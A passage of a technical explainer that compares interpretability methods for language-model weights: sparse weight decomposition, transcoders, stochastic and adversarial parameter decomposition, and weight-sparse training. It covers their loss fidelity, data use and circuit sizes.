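The solver also fixes how the budget is split between A and B. For the GPT-2 matrix, B gets a quarter of its possible entries, and A gets the rest of the budget. At s = 0.5, the average component therefore reads 1,344 of the 3,072 neurons and writes to 192 of the 768 outputs. That is 1,536 edges, 40% as many as an SVD component has. At s = 0.75 it has 768 edges, or 20%. Still, a component that reads 44% of a layer's neurons, as the average one does at s = 0.5, is hardly localised. Shafran and colleagues allowed their activation components only 1% of neurons.

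Which entries of B are zero also depends on the axes of the residual stream, which in theory have no special status. B starts as the identity, so each component begins as a single residual coordinate, which may tie the result more closely to those axes.

### Fidelity and data

Yan and colleagues first replaced one MLP matrix at a time and measured the rise in the model's next-token loss on held-out text. They compared SWD with transcoders, which here predicted the matrix's output from its input, and with a variant of VPD, a parameter decomposition method described below. The table gives the tokens each method used and the rise in loss. For each model, it shows the narrower of two transcoders.

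| Model | SWD, s = 0.5 | Transcoder | VPD variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16,384 tokens, 0.0009 | 2.0 million, 0.0005 | 4.2 million, 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 tokens, 0.0012 | 25.2 million, 0.0017 | 16.8 million, 0.0007 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 tokens, 0.0007 | 33.6 million, −0.0001 | 4.2 million, 0.0012 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens, 0.0007 | 25.2 million, 0.0015 | 16.8 million, 0.0009 |
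| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens, −0.0004 | 134.2 million, 0.0004 | 200 million, 0.0018 |

SWD uses less than 1% of the baselines' data in every row of the table, as claimed, probably because it starts from the trained weights and needs text only to estimate G, whereas a transcoder has to learn the whole mapping. The claim does not hold for the sparser setting. On the Qwen2.5 models, the s = 0.75 factorisations tested later used 1.05 million tokens, between 3% and 25% of what the baselines in the table used. These figures do not include computation.

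### Edges needed for a task

A *circuit* is a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour. Yan and colleagues used four tasks: continuing a span of years with a later year, naming the right person in a sentence about two people, completing the documentation of a function, and choosing a gendered pronoun. The Qwen tests left out the first. For each task, they ranked components by their estimated contribution to the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong ones. They then ran two tests on new examples:

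- *Sufficiency* is the share of that preference that remains when they keep the top-ranked components and hold every other component at its average value.
- *Necessity* is how far the preference falls when they hold only the top-ranked components at their averages.

They compared methods by the fewest edges needed to reach a given score. SWD needed fewer than the transcoders and the VPD variant on both GPT-2 and the Qwen models. On Qwen3.5-27B, however, the wider transcoder and the VPD variant fell outside the 0.001 tolerance set for matching losses, so only the comparison with the narrower transcoder is properly matched.

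In a repeat of the GPT-2 test that set components to zero instead of their averages, SWD at s = 0.75 needed 12,303 edges to keep the full preference on the years task, and the transcoder with 3,072 features needed 184,320. The transcoder used 48 features with 3,840 edges each. If SWD's components had the average 768 edges, it used about 16 of them. So roughly a factor of three of the saving in edges came from using fewer components, and a factor of five came from each component having fewer edges, which the budget guarantees. SWD at s = 0.75 also raised the language model's loss by 0.0083, compared with 0.0005 for the transcoder, so this comparison was not matched either.

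High sufficiency is weak evidence when only one matrix changes, because the rest of the network is intact. If the matrix matters little to a task, almost any handful of its components will have high sufficiency. Necessity is a stricter test because removing the components must make performance on the task worse.

### The dense controls and the version without data

Yan and colleagues ran the same procedure on two exact, dense factorisations of the GPT-2 matrix to check whether factorising alone explains the small circuits. One was the full SVD, and the other used a random rotation for B, repeated with ten seeds. Both needed more edges than SWD, although they reproduced the matrix almost perfectly.

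SWD's advantage is much larger in edges than in components, but the edge gap mostly follows from the sparsity constraint. A dense component has 3,840 edges, so SWD at s = 0.5 would use 60% fewer even if it needed as many components. The number of components is the fairer comparison. The dense factorisations were competitive by that measure on the two-person task and at low necessity levels on the documentation task, while SWD needed fewer components in most other cases. The controls therefore support the modest claim that sparse factors often concentrate a task in fewer components.

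Another version uses no text and replaces G with the identity matrix, so that every input direction counts equally. At s = 0.75 it left 13% of the matrix's sum of squares unexplained, compared with 17% for the activation-weighted version, but at high sparsity it raised the language model's loss more. This is expected, because the activation-weighted version is less accurate on directions that the network rarely uses in exchange for accuracy on those it uses often.

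The components from this version were still useful for some tasks. At s = 0.375, three of them kept 96% of the preference on the documentation task. The years task needed 256 components, a third of the total, to keep 99%. The pronoun task gave the weakest results.

### Whole MLP blocks and whole models

SWD's advantage shrank when Yan and colleagues replaced both matrices of an MLP block and kept the nonlinear function between them. SWD often needed fewer edges to reach the same necessity, but a standard transcoder was competitive on sufficiency and the number of components. Components of the block's input matrix also interact, because the nonlinear function acts on their sum. Among 8,128 pairs of the most active components, the median interaction was about 9% as large as the components' individual effects.

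They then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, leaving 26.8 million nonzero entries, about 68% fewer than in the dense matrices. The errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero values on 16.4 million more tokens, with the zeros fixed, lowered it to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

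This comparison favours SWD in two ways. It does not count the text used to train GPT-2, which is fair only if a dense model already exists. The extra training also minimises the loss on text without requiring the result to match GPT-2's predictions, so the repaired network may compute some things differently from the original.

People may not be able to understand the components of a small circuit. Yan and colleagues had a language model label six components that ranked highly for the years task, and four of the labels concerned numbers, dates or measurements. The labels came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and many of the quoted passages are about lobsters and include body lengths and the dates of species names. A comparison with randomly chosen components would show whether four out of six is unusual. Yan and colleagues also accept that the factorisation is not unique and can change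 with the text sample, the starting point and the budget.

### Parameter decomposition

An SWD component has few edges but can be active on every token. *Parameter decomposition* also writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, possibly more than the matrix has rows or columns. Their vectors can be dense, and sparsity instead means that the network needs few components for each token.

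The approach began with *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation it needs. A small additional network gives every component an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. Training multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same, so a component must be kept whole when g = 1 but may be partly or wholly removed when g = 0. A penalty on the sum of the importances, each raised to a power, pushes most of them towards zero.

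Testing many combinations matters because two components can have opposite effects on the output that cancel. Removing both then leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced VPD, which also searches for the combination of component removals that does the most damage. They applied it to all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 components, about 10,000 were ever meaningfully used, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

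The original model's loss was 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with every component present and 2.94 with only the components of nonzero importance, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A 20-step search for harmful removals changed the model's predictions moderately, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ) of 0.83. After 160 steps the divergence was 25 and the predictions had collapsed. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches is not necessarily desirable, but the result shows that removing supposedly unimportant components is safe for most combinations, not all.

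Scale is the main difficulty. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), demonstrations of these methods had reached about 100 million parameters. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the earlier method to GPT-2 Small, but decomposed it for only two sentences, about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. The decomposition had 96 active components, and suppressing one or two of them sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey) also decomposes only the computation for chosen inputs and leaves everything else to one catch-all component.

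Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed an attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B by training components to reproduce the matrix's own output and tying each one to a feature of an SAE trained alongside. On one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a judge picked out the one text of five that did not belong 62% of the time for their components and 20% of the time, which is chance, for VPD's. Yan and colleagues also got poor results from VPD. With its original objective, it did not match the other methods' loss on GPT-2 even after 1.6 billion tokens. Both groups decomposed one matrix of a trained model, whereas VPD was originally demonstrated by decomposing every layer together, so these tests may understate what it can do. But both groups agree that matching the final output alone is too weak a signal for decomposing a single matrix.

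Cao and colleagues also describe SWD as limited in interpretability, but their experiments do not include it.

### Training with sparse weights

The remaining approach is to train a network with sparse weights, so that its matrices need no factorisation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can trace them individually.

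On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. One circuit predicts whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit has nine edges, and its four main parts have only 41 edges in the whole network.

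Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If so, a very long list should dilute the average, and long lists did make the model close nested lists wrongly. They caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

The models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software and fewer dead neurons could reduce this, but the researchers expect that networks with scattered zeros will never be nearly as efficient as dense ones. As of late 2026, Barez and colleagues still report that the models need substantial compute and are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

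The model trained from scratch in Yan and colleagues' comparison was much less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues. About 32% of its weights were nonzero, and it did not limit activations, whereas Gao and colleagues allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero. It matched SWD on two tasks but failed the necessity test on the other two. The candidates for this model were only MLP neurons, which may explain part of the failure, since the two-person task is known to rely heavily on attention.

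To apply their method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps between the two at every layer. When they changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model and mapped the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

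Sparse training may even make individual weights interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.
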